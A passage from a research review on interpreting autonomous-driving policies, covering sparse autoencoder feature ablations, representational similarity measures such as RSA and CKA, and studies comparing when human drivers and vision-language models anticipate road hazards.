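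A researcher could test whether the policy responds to the traffic light or the car ahead by changing each independently. If the light is visible and the score still changes with the car, the policy is relying on the wrong cue. However, GTRS gives full marks for traffic-light compliance when there is no traffic light, so a high score doesn't mean that the model has detected a green light.

### Better driving or more cautious driving

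Motzkus and Bernhard then set three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several scores, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it.

| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
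| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The new score is also about 0.07 higher than the original model's 0.524, but that gain is smaller than the difference between the best and worst dictionaries in the earlier table.

The removal could have corrected a faulty concept, or it could have just made the car more cautious. A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative. But in their examples, the model replaces risky paths with ones that keep to the lane, so it may be doing more than slowing down.

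To find out, a researcher could slow the original model until its progress also fell to 0.538, then compare the two models' collisions. Removing random sets of three features would show whether any three have the same effect. It would also help to know where the car slows, because a corrected concept should change its behaviour in particular situations, such as near parked vans, but not on the clear motorway of clip D. For now, "more cautious" is the better-supported description, because nobody has said which concept the three features represent.

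In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered features whose content they had examined, using dictionaries that group several directions into blocks. In one simulated scene, strengthening a direction within a block that responded to the rear ends of cars made the car slow down and avoid a truck, with no loss of progress. In another, removing a block that responded to roads also prevented a collision, but progress fell to about 0.75. The researchers had searched for interventions that worked in these two scenes. The changes were about 10 and 2.5 times as large as the original activity, so they reveal little about how the model normally uses the features.

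### Control directions in motion prediction

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, started with named properties and used sparse autoencoders to refine them. They studied three models that predict where road users will go next. To find a direction for speed, they subtracted the models' internal activity for slow road users from their activity for fast ones, then used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a single direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's activity made it predict faster or slower motion. They used the same method to find directions for acceleration, turning left or right, and pedestrian versus vehicle.

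Of the autoencoders tested, which had 16 to 512 features, the one with 128 worked best. With it, the predicted speed responded slightly more evenly to the size of the push, and R² rose from 0.969 to 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The directions for speed, acceleration and vehicle type all lay within 12 degrees of one another, and the autoencoder brought them slightly closer together. Unrelated directions in a representation of this size would be roughly 90 degrees apart. Taş and Wagner expected the overlap because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. Linear probes could still tell vehicles from pedestrians, so the models had kept that distinction. But pushing the representation along the "vehicle" direction would also make the model predict faster motion, which would be wrong for a slow-moving van.

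### Scoring features against expert categories

None of these studies compares features with categories measured in experienced drivers. A researcher could ask such drivers to label a set of clips, then check which features are active in the clips that share a label. Suppose the drivers agree that someone hidden from view could emerge in 40 of 100 clips, of which 24 show parked vans and 16 show concealed driveways. The table shows three invented features, with precision, recall and F1 calculated as for a probe.

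| Feature | Active in | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 22 van clips, 2 safe clips | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| W | 14 driveway clips, 2 other safe clips | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| V or W | 36 of the 40 clips, 4 safe clips | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| S | All 40 clips, 40 safe clips | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

V and S have almost the same F1 for opposite reasons. V covers only part of the drivers' category, and W covers most of the rest, so the policy has split it. S covers the whole category but merges it with many safe scenes, perhaps because it responds to streets in general. If one feature had scored 0.90 alone, the match would be one-to-one. If no feature or small group of features does better than it would with shuffled labels, the category has no counterpart in that dictionary. A feature can also have no counterpart among the drivers' categories. (A later section covers concepts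 that researchers extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.)

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes two ways to match learned features to known true features. One pairs each learned feature with the true feature it fits best, and the other allows each true feature only one partner. Applied to drivers' categories, the second method would leave W unmatched and so penalise the split.

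In a large dictionary, some feature will probably fit any category by luck. Tao and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the best unit for each object on one set of drives and scoring it on others. Their highest average F1 across cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights was 0.35. Roads scored 0.67 with the same method, so the other three averaged about 0.24. The test was demanding because a unit had to mark out where the object was in the picture. Even so, if single units match cars this poorly, a single feature for "place where someone could step out" may be too much to expect.

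A feature may split along a distinction that drivers would recognise, such as the distance to a "car ahead", or one they probably wouldn't, such as the car's colour. Kim and colleagues describe a language model in which one feature responded to words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked sensible until an expert compared the two. Similarly, a feature for parked vans might miss white ones because another feature covers them, and a warning system that used only the first feature would miss them too.

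### Different dictionaries and different labellers

The size of the dictionary can determine whether a match looks one-to-one or split. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one at a time. The limit on active features encourages this. In driving, "van" and "residential street" could become "van on a residential street" without any change in the policy. Leask and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and they conclude that no size gives a definitive list of features.

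Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features were shared. TopK autoencoders, the type Motzkus and Bernhard chose, were more sensitive to the starting weights than an older design. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that recurring features carry most of the useful signal. Unstable features often come from a group of directions that recurs across training runs but is divided into features differently each time. Researchers should therefore train several dictionaries and give more weight to matches that recur.

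People also disagree about what features mean. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to judge features from a language model and the explanations that other models had written for them. The experts' agreement was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect). The study classed about 45 per cent of its 16,384 features as having no coherent pattern, but most of those labels came from a classifier trained on the experts' judgements. Among the features the experts judged by hand, the share was 18 to 24 per cent.

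Suggested names can bias experts' judgement. One expert, given the suggestion "missing", looked for that word in the examples, found few matches and marked the explanation as faulty. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the explanation had been right.

Labels can also be too vague to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) counts only 235 different labels among 722 hand-labelled features, with "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them. In GTRS, the label "car ahead" similarly covers several features that have different effects on the scores.

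### Whether the autoencoder is needed

Some critics doubt that sparse autoencoders find a network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near random values. On language models, these scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well at changing the model's output. They also made artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, the autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The 99.5 per cent of variance explained in GTRS is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the model's real features. A partly random dictionary would be a useful baseline.

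Chanin examined six standard tests for autoencoders and found two unreliable. At some settings, both gave an autoencoder lower scores the longer it trained.

Simpler methods often do as well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and they made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results from simple methods when looking for spurious correlations and poor-quality data. In driving, Gagvani and colleagues used their features to help the planner choose between paths, reducing its error by 3.44 per cent. Using the planner's raw activity instead gave 80 per cent of that improvement. Most of these comparisons involve tasks chosen in advance, so they are weaker evidence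 against using autoencoders to find unexpected categories.

The alternative may be to study the policy's own units, usually called neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100 per cent were. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering language models through their neurons worked about as well as trained methods, though neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term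 aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts and now favours work with nearer-term uses in safety. It is probably worth examining a driving policy's neurons before training a dictionary.

Whichever units the researcher uses, experienced drivers could help interpret them without naming anything. They would watch the clips that activate a feature most, then choose which of two new clips activates it more, and the researcher would check their answers against the policy's activations. If experienced drivers do better than novices, the feature probably tracks something people learn from driving. If both groups do no better than chance, any name the researcher has given the feature is suspect.

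## Comparing how people and models group the same scenes

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine a policy one concept or feature at a time. To find out whether a policy groups situations as experienced drivers do, a researcher has to check across many situations whether the scenes that drivers group are also close together in the policy's representation. A driver's mind and a policy have no units in common, so the usual methods compare only the relations between scenes.

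### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brains with one another and with models. Pairing each neuron with a unit in a network is difficult and, according to *Representational geometry*, generally requires a separate set of data. RSA avoids this by describing each system through the distances between its responses to the same items. If x_i and x_j are a system's representations of clips i and j, then

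D_ij = d(x_i, x_j)

RSA(X, Y) = correlation between the distances in D^X and those in D^Y,

taken over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of N clips. For drivers, D_ij can be the share of people who put clips i and j in different groups.

The method leaves the researcher to choose both the distance d and the correlation, as Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the distances, while Spearman's uses only their order.

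The four clips show what can go wrong. Suppose a policy represents each clip with two numbers, an event value and a surroundings value. The event value is 3 if a hazard materialises and 0 if not. The surroundings value is 1 on the street with the parked van and 0 on the motorway. The representations are A = (3, 1), B = (0, 1), C = (3, 0) and D = (0, 0). The table compares the straight-line distances between them with two ways a person might sort the clips, where 0 means the person puts a pair together and 1 means they separate it.

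| Pair | Policy's distance | Sorting by what happened | Sorting by surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |
| A–C | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| A–D | √10 = 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | √10 = 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| C–D | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |

For Pearson's correlation, subtract each column's average (2.39 for the policy, 0.67 for each way of sorting), multiply the policy's remainders by the person's, and add up the six products. The total is 2.77 for sorting by what happened and −1.23 for sorting by surroundings. The squared remainders add up to 5.80 for the policy and 1.33 for each way of sorting, so

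what happened: 2.77 / √(5.80 × 1.33) = +1.00

surroundings: −1.23 / √(5.80 × 1.33) = −0.44.

The surroundings value identifies the street without error, and a linear probe would classify all four clips correctly. This is true although the policy seems to ignore the surroundings, or even to group clips whose surroundings differ.

The surroundings score is negative because there are so few clips. With only four, sorting by event and sorting by surroundings correlate at −0.50, so a policy that matched one perfectly would score −0.50 on the other. With ten clips of each kind, represented in the same way, the policy would score +0.96 for event and +0.19 for surroundings. The surroundings score is still low because the event value varies three times as much as the surroundings value and so dominates the distances. Spearman's correlation on the original four clips gives +0.87 for event and 0.00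 for surroundings.

### Odd-one-out judgements and kernel alignment

People find it hard to put a number on how alike two scenes are. In an odd-one-out task, they instead see three scenes and pick the one that differs most, leaving the two they consider most alike. To get a model's choice, a researcher calculates the similarity of each of the three pairs and takes the scene outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. The score is the share of triplets on which the model and the person choose the same scene.

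The grouping can depend on how the researcher calculates S. Among clips A, B and D, a person who sorts by surroundings would pair A with B and leave out D. Measuring distance in the invented policy's representation instead pairs B with D and leaves out A. But some studies use the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. It is 1 for A and B and 0 for each pair that includes D, so it pairs A with B, as the person would. The two measures disagree because D happens to be (0, 0). If the researcher first subtracts the average of the four clips from each one, the dot product also pairs B with D.

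Centred kernel alignment (CKA) includes that subtraction. Let X hold one system's centred representations, with a row for each clip, and let Y hold the other's. The linear version, which *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) sets out in a critique of similarity analysis, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if someone rotates a representation or multiplies all of it by the same number. For the invented policy, ‖XᵀX‖ is √(9² + 1²) = 9.06. If Y records whether a hazard materialised, CKA is 9/9.06 = 0.99. If Y records the surroundings, it is 1/9.06 = 0.11.

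A further measure, Procrustes distance, rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining difference.

### Changing the weight of the surroundings

Multiplying the surroundings value by a constant changes all these scores without adding any information.

| Surroundings value multiplied by | RSA, what happened | RSA, surroundings | CKA, what happened | CKA, surroundings |
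|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.44 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 3 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 9 | −0.44 | +1.00 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The policy's next layer could do this multiplication itself.

Any measure of distance between traffic scenes involves such weights, even one that a person designs. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *Uncovering variability in human driving behavior*, searched recordings of German motorways for scenes similar to a chosen example, comparing the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. They gave one metre sideways the same weight as ten metres along the road, because a few metres sideways can put a vehicle in another lane.

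A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results can make the invented policy match whichever drivers they like. Learning the weights from some clips and testing them on others is fairer, but it shows whether someone could recover the drivers' grouping from the layer, which is closer to what a probe tests. Unweighted distances show how the layer itself groups scenes.

### The noise ceiling

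In RSA, researchers usually estimate two bounds on the noise ceiling, the best score that people's disagreements allow. If D_i is the set of distances for person i, then

upper bound = average over i of corr(D_i, average of everyone)

lower bound = average over i of corr(D_i, average of everyone except i).

Suppose seven of ten experienced drivers sort the four clips by surroundings and three sort them by what happened. The upper and lower bounds are then 0.61 and 0.53. The invented policy's average correlation with the ten drivers is −0.01. Multiplying the surroundings value by 9 raises it to 0.57, which is between the bounds and about as high as any model could score with these drivers.

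The ceiling can also be too low. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two people may use the same concept but represent it in ways that don't match. That difference counts as noise in the ceiling, so a model could reach the ceiling without having the concept. In their experiments, the easy-task networks looked very similar to the hard-task ones but couldn't do the hard tasks.

### Comparisons using pictures of objects

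The largest sets of human judgements are about objects rather than roads. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million choices by 5,301 online workers, who picked the odd one out from sets of three photographs. The photographs covered 1,854 kinds of object. The team that collected the choices had shown 1,000 of the sets to 25 people each, and estimated from their disagreements that a model could match at most 67.22 per cent of choices, compared with a third by guessing.

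Networks that classified photographs more accurately were hardly any better at matching people's choices (r = 0.099). A network's size and design also made little difference, but its training data and training objective mattered. If the same is true of driving, a policy's driving score will be a poor predictor of how it groups scenes.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also learned weights like those in the four-clip example. Their method finds a matrix W that multiplies each representation, so that the similarity of items i and j becomes S_ij = (Wx_i)·(Wx_j). The probability that a person pairs a and b from a triplet is

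exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)],

and training makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible. On objects left out of this training, the networks trained on captioned pictures, along with one trained on a huge set of labelled photographs, matched 60 to 61.5 per cent of choices. The same weights improved agreement with people who had arranged two other sets of pictures on a screen by similarity. The networks therefore contained much of the information behind people's groupings but gave it the wrong emphasis. The results also varied by concept. Groupings based on food or animals were easy to recover, but those based on sport or royalty were not.

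A single score can't show which concepts two systems share. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) therefore treated an image classifier as another participant. They calculated the classifier's choices on 20 million triplets, then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict those choices and another set that would predict 4.7 million human choices. They found 70 dimensions for the classifier and 68 for people.

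The overall RSA score was moderate (r = 0.55). The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but the correlations declined steadily across the rest. Some dimensions that seemed to match had different contents. People's animal dimension was consistently high for animals, while the network's counterpart was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are or what people know about them, whereas the network relied more on appearance, such as roundness or colour.

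Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. A policy that paired clips A and B because their gardens and kerbs match would likewise agree with an experienced driver for the wrong reason.

### Answers about Peruvian traffic

Two studies have used similar methods on street scenes. Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Robusto-1 Dataset*, showed seven five-second dashcam clips from Peru to nine Peruvian volunteers aged 18 to 30 and six vision-language models. They asked 15 questions about each clip. Five were specific to the clip, five were multiple-choice or asked for a rating or a count, and five were hypothetical. One multiple-choice question was whether the situation was hazardous for the driver. The researchers used a language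 model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, measured how similar each person's or model's answers were to one another, and compared these patterns of similarity across people and models.

The models answered much like one another on all three types of question. People agreed strongly with one another on the multiple-choice questions, less on the questions about a specific clip, and hardly at all on the hypothetical ones. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions probably comes from their format, since one "yes" or rating looks like another.

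One hypothetical question was what would have had to happen for the driver to crash. It comes closest to asking about potential hazards, because someone watching clip B could mention a child running out from behind the van. But if people hardly agree on such questions, the noise ceiling is close to zero, and a low score provides little information about the model. Nine people are also too few to tell whether the disagreement was related to experience.

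Robusto-1 compares answers, not internal representations. Cusipuma and colleagues say that matching answers are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be aligned internally. In their review of representational alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues compare systems that give the same answers but differ internally to computer programs that sort a list into the same order by very different steps. The systems tested were also general-purpose models answering questions, so the results don't show how a driving policy groups the clips.

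### Brain responses to Berlin streets

Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, did examine internal representations. They analysed recordings from 63 adults who had looked at 56 pictures of Berlin streets while electrodes on the scalp measured their brain activity. The viewers saw each street nine times and rated it each time for a different quality, such as safety, beauty or stress. Tan and Deng measured how different the brain responses to each pair of streets were, mainly between 150 and 500 milliseconds after the picture's time marker. They compared these distances with those in 13 vision models and three simpler descriptions of the images. They also tested how well each could predict the ratings of streets left out of training. These are some of the results:

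| Source of the distances | Match with brain responses, as a share of the noise ceiling | Correlation between predicted and actual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B, a model trained on unlabelled images | 51% | 0.81 |
| Strength of edges at different angles | 36% | 0.51 |
| SigLIP SO400M, a model trained on captioned images | 21% | 0.87 |
| The viewers' own ratings | 14% | not applicable |

Of the 16 image-based descriptions, the model that predicted the ratings best matched the brain responses worst. Across all 16, how well a description predicted the ratings was not reliably related to how well it matched the brain responses. Predicting a rating requires only that the information can be extracted from the model, as with a linear probe, whereas matching the brain responses depends on how the model arranges all the streets relative to one another.

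The ceiling was low, with a lower bound of only 0.193, because the viewers' recordings agreed weakly with one another. In the last row of the table, the viewers' own ratings matched their brain responses less well than any of the image-based descriptions did, so early brain activity recorded at the scalp doesn't seem to be organised by the judgements people go on to make. A driving policy could match that activity poorly and still group streets as drivers do when they sort clips, and sorting is the more relevant comparison for expert categories.

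### Agreement that comes from the clips

High similarity scores can be as misleading as low ones, because two systems that process the same pictures inherit some of the resemblances between those pictures. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrates this with two networks that had random noise added to every weight. Their CKA similarity was very high, even though the noise should have given them quite different functions. After a correction for similarity among the inputs, their score was 0.43, much lower than the score for a trained network and a further-trained version of it.

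The Berlin data had a different kind of confound, because every viewer saw the same 28 streets in one block of the experiment and the other 28 in a second block. Before Tan and Deng corrected for this, a matrix that only separated the two blocks reached 78 per cent of the noise ceiling. After the correction, no vision model came close to 78 per cent.

Even an untrained vision network would probably place clips A and B close together, because they share almost every pixel. Its grouping of the four clips would then be closer to an experienced driver's than most novices' groupings are.

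The choice of clips can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this with recordings of speech. They compared models against a known arrangement of vowels, given by the first two resonances of the vocal tract. Models trained on speech and other audio had a median RSA score of 0.90, and simple descriptions of the sound spectrum scored 0.85. Untrained networks still scored 0.50, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33. Without these baselines, a score of 0.50 might have looked moderately good.

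They then varied which vowels they compared while keeping the number the same. This changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, while the gap they wanted to measure was 0.0545. Increasing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 changed it by 0.005. If a driving study used only clips chosen because experienced drivers and novices respond to them differently, that choice could shift its results in the same way, and adding more such clips wouldn't correct the shift. The ranking of the speech models was more robust than the ranking of languages, which suggests that comparing several policies on one set of clips is safer than comparing results from different countries.

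### When measures disagree

RSA and CKA often give similar results. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people view scenes, the two measures correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains mathematically why they should usually rise and fall together but can still rank models differently, especially when a representation contains redundant features.

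Agreement between measures is only partial evidence that they are right. In the four-clip example, RSA and CKA both give the surroundings a low score because both give more weight to whatever varies most. Checking one against the other would not have revealed the surroundings value, but a probe would have.

A low similarity score doesn't prove that two systems work differently. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs have certain symmetries, networks that do the same task equally well can have quite different similarity matrices. In some cases, a network's matrix drifts during training while its function stays the same.

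### Context and expertise

People's judgements of similarity depend on what they are comparing and why. A driver might consider a clip of a residential street distinctive among motorway clips but ordinary among clips of other residential streets. Instructions also affect these judgements. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used six versions of an odd-one-out task, in which about 100 people each judged pictures or words by appearance, by concept or by the settings in which things occur. It used a separate distance matrix for each version.

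A policy's layer usually gives one representation per scene, regardless of which other scenes it is being compared with. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* presents a way to adjust similarities for context, which improved a model's odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 per cent in a task where people also saw a fourth image as context. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, found that models trained on similarity ratings performed very differently depending on the context in which people gave the ratings.

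However, Tan and Deng found no detectable change in the pattern of brain responses when viewers were about to rate a street for a different quality. Context may affect the judgement more than it affects the early response to the picture, or scalp electrodes may be too coarse to detect the change. In either case, a study that relies on judgements has to choose its instructions carefully. A policy forms its representation in order to drive, so it makes sense to ask drivers to sort clips by how they would drive. Asking a separate group to sort by the similarity of the hazards would show how much the sorting depends on the instructions.

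A more basic problem is that none of these studies selected people for their skill at the task. The object judgements came from online workers, the Berlin recordings from ordinary adults and the Peruvian answers from young volunteers. Since novices and experienced drivers tend to sort road clips differently, a policy compared with a mixed group might score well by resembling the less experienced members.

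Research on chess has already separated experts from novices. In *The effects of learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, 20 experts and 20 novices did a chess task in a brain scanner, and the researchers applied RSA to both the scans and artificial networks. A later section covers the evidence from chess.

### A direct test for driving

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study for driving that gives novices, experienced drivers and a driving policy the same clips. Borowsky and colleagues compared novices with experienced drivers but did not test a driving policy. Cusipuma and colleagues compared people with models, without separating drivers by skill or examining representations.

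The clips for such a study should vary the hazard and the surroundings independently. A researcher could build ten locations in a simulator and make four versions of each:

| Could someone emerge unseen? | A hazard materialises | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: a van stands beside an open pavement | A pedestrian steps out from behind the van | Nobody appears |
| No: the same van stands flush against a long wall | A pedestrian crosses in full view | Nobody appears |

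In this set of 40 clips, sorting by what happened and sorting by surroundings correlate at only −0.03, compared with −0.50 for the original four. The same approach worked with simpler images in *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, which used 256 patterns that varied independently in contrast, colour, orientation and fineness of detail. The distance matrices for these properties were almost uncorrelated. The road clips would also solve most of the shared-pixel problem, because clips from the same location look most alike, and each location contains every combination of hazard and surroundings. Some locations should use a hedge or a bus shelter instead of a van.

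Recorded traffic would be harder to match. Siebinga and colleagues found 250 similar motorway scenes automatically, but their method leaves out scenery, so it would not show whether a van blocks the view. Drivers also responded differently to these nearly identical scenes. Within three seconds, 26 changed lanes, 62 slowed by more than 1 per cent and 162 did neither.

Both groups of drivers would sort the 40 clips. Sorting is more practical here than a full odd-one-out task, which would require 9,880 triplets. The researcher would record the policy's activity on the same clips, along with that of an untrained copy, and fit

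D = β₀ + β₁(what happened) + β₂(surroundings) + β₃(location) + error

separately to the distances for novices, experienced drivers, the policy and the untrained copy. Each term in brackets is 0 for a pair of clips that share the property and 1 for a pair that don't. If earlier sorting results hold, β₂ should be larger relative to β₁ for experienced drivers than for novices. The question is then which group the policy resembles, and whether its β₂ is larger than that of the untrained copy.

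The researcher should choose the layer and learn any weights using five locations, then test them on the other five. It would also be wise to check whether the result holds when some locations are left out at random, because ten locations would be a small sample. In the Berlin study, differences between models were often consistent across viewers but disappeared when Tan and Deng resampled the streets.

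If the policy matches experienced drivers without reweighting, it groups these scenes as they do. If it matches them only after reweighting, the layer contains the distinction but gives it little weight, as in the invented policy. The researcher would then need to weaken the surroundings feature and check whether the car still slows down beside the van.

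## Comparing when people and models notice danger

Drivers need a category such as "van that could hide a pedestrian" before anyone steps out. Suppose the pedestrian in clip A appears 8 metres ahead, and the car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², about the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. The car needs 11 metres to stop from 30 mph, so it hits the pedestrian at about 16 mph. If it had been travelling at 20 mph, it would have stopped in 5 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

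Danger on the road often comes with some warning. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) describes 523 road scenarios in which a clue comes before the danger. The median time between the clue and the visible danger is 1.63 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 22 metres. In the largest group, with 153 scenarios, a road user is out of sight, but the road layout or someone else's reaction suggests they may be there.

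A system that misses such clues may have too little time left to stop. *CoSel* (2026) presents a driving system that can also use roadside sensors, and its simulated tests include 40 scenarios in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The system hit the pedestrian in 11 of them. In nine of those, the pedestrian entered the lane about a second after becoming visible, which was less time than the car needed to stop.

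Researchers have used three methods to compare when people and models notice danger. They ask both to predict or warn at successive moments, compare where people look with what influences a model's answer, or add or remove a hazard to see whether a policy changes its plan.

### Predicting accidents from two-second clips

In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) used 50 driving videos that end in an accident and 50 that don't. They discarded the last half-second before each collision, or before the end of the video if there was no collision, and cut the previous six seconds into five overlapping clips. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order and said whether an accident would happen in the next few seconds. Five vision-language models answered the same question. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the two possible answers, for the drivers and three of the models.

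| Time from end of clip to event | 4.5 s | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The drivers improved greatly as the event approached, but the models improved only a little. Agreement among the drivers also rose, from a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.13 to 0.77. When the researchers asked a model the question in six wordings, agreement among its answers stayed below 0.3.

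In the earliest clips, Gemini and o4-mini scored higher than the drivers. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because tossing a coin would score about 0.50 and always answering "no accident" would score 0.33. The drivers' later improvement came mainly from the accident videos, so at first they may have been reluctant to predict a crash, which would be sensible on real roads, where crashes are rare. In signal detection terms, their low early score could reflect a strict criterion as well as poor sensitivity.

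The participants were ordinary drivers with at least a year's experience. Ryu and Wallraven did not compare them with novices, so the results don't show whether the improvement depends on skill. The task also tests whether people predict what happens, so "no accident" is the right answer to clip B (the van with nobody behind it), even if a good driver would be careful there. Newer models have superseded all five that were tested.

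### False alarms and early warnings

In an early trial reported in *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 54 clips from official British hazard perception material, as still frames 0.2 seconds apart. Both models failed because they gave too many false alarms. GPT-4o reported a hazard in 270 of the 272 hazardous frames, but also in 1,139 of the 1,223 safe ones. Its alarms were correct 19 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent if it had reported a hazard in every frame.

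By the formulas given earlier, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of about 1, the same as the two invented drivers. Its criterion was about −2, compared with −0.5 for the more cautious driver. One of its false alarms was for a pedestrian near the kerb who might have been about to cross. Experienced drivers sometimes respond to such people too, but unlike GPT-4o, they don't report a hazard in nine-tenths of uneventful footage.

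*PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests whether models warn of danger at the right time while a video plays. False alarms were still a problem, and on driving clips the models' main fault was warning before the labelled period of risk began. On clips of normal driving, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 38.9 false warnings per clip.

A warning that comes before the labelled period may be correct. Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, tested this by showing three people and six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the same five-second stretches of video, each as 31 still frames. At each moment, they decided whether to warn and rated the risk on a five-level scale. On 35 of 120 accident clips (29 per cent), most of the people first warned before the labelled onset of the hazard. Most of the people warned similarly early in 10 per cent of clips with no hazard,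 so false alarms probably don't explain all of these early warnings.

Vasileva then compared each person's and model's risk ratings one second before the labelled onset and half a second after it. A clip scored 1 if the rating rose, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it fell. The people averaged 0.73. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored only about 0.06 lower, roughly level with the weakest of the three people, and the other four models scored 0.14 to 0.18 lower. Ryu and Wallraven's study used a different task, but its almost flat scores for older models are a poor guide to the best current ones.

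The models also made their errors at different times. One second before onset, Opus 5.5 already warned on 57 per cent of hazard clips, compared with 25 per cent for people. Half a second before the accident, people warned on 84 per cent of clips, Astra on 69 per cent, Argon on 66 per cent and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL on only 19 per cent.

Opus 5.5 warned on 16 per cent of stretches from clips with no hazard, so it wasn't warning all the time. It may have recognised surroundings where an accident was more likely, as an experienced driver might. But the clips with no hazard came from a different collection than most of the accident clips, and the model may have been responding to some other difference between the collections.

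Models trained specifically to predict accidents can warn earlier still. The model in *FLaRA* (2026) warns an average of 3.7 seconds before the event, while the alert times labelled in its data average 1.9 seconds before. *FLaRA* concludes that the model detects danger well before a person could recognise it. Vasileva's results give reason to doubt this, because people watching her clips also often warned before the labelled time. To support the claim, researchers would need to show people the same footage and ask when they would warn.

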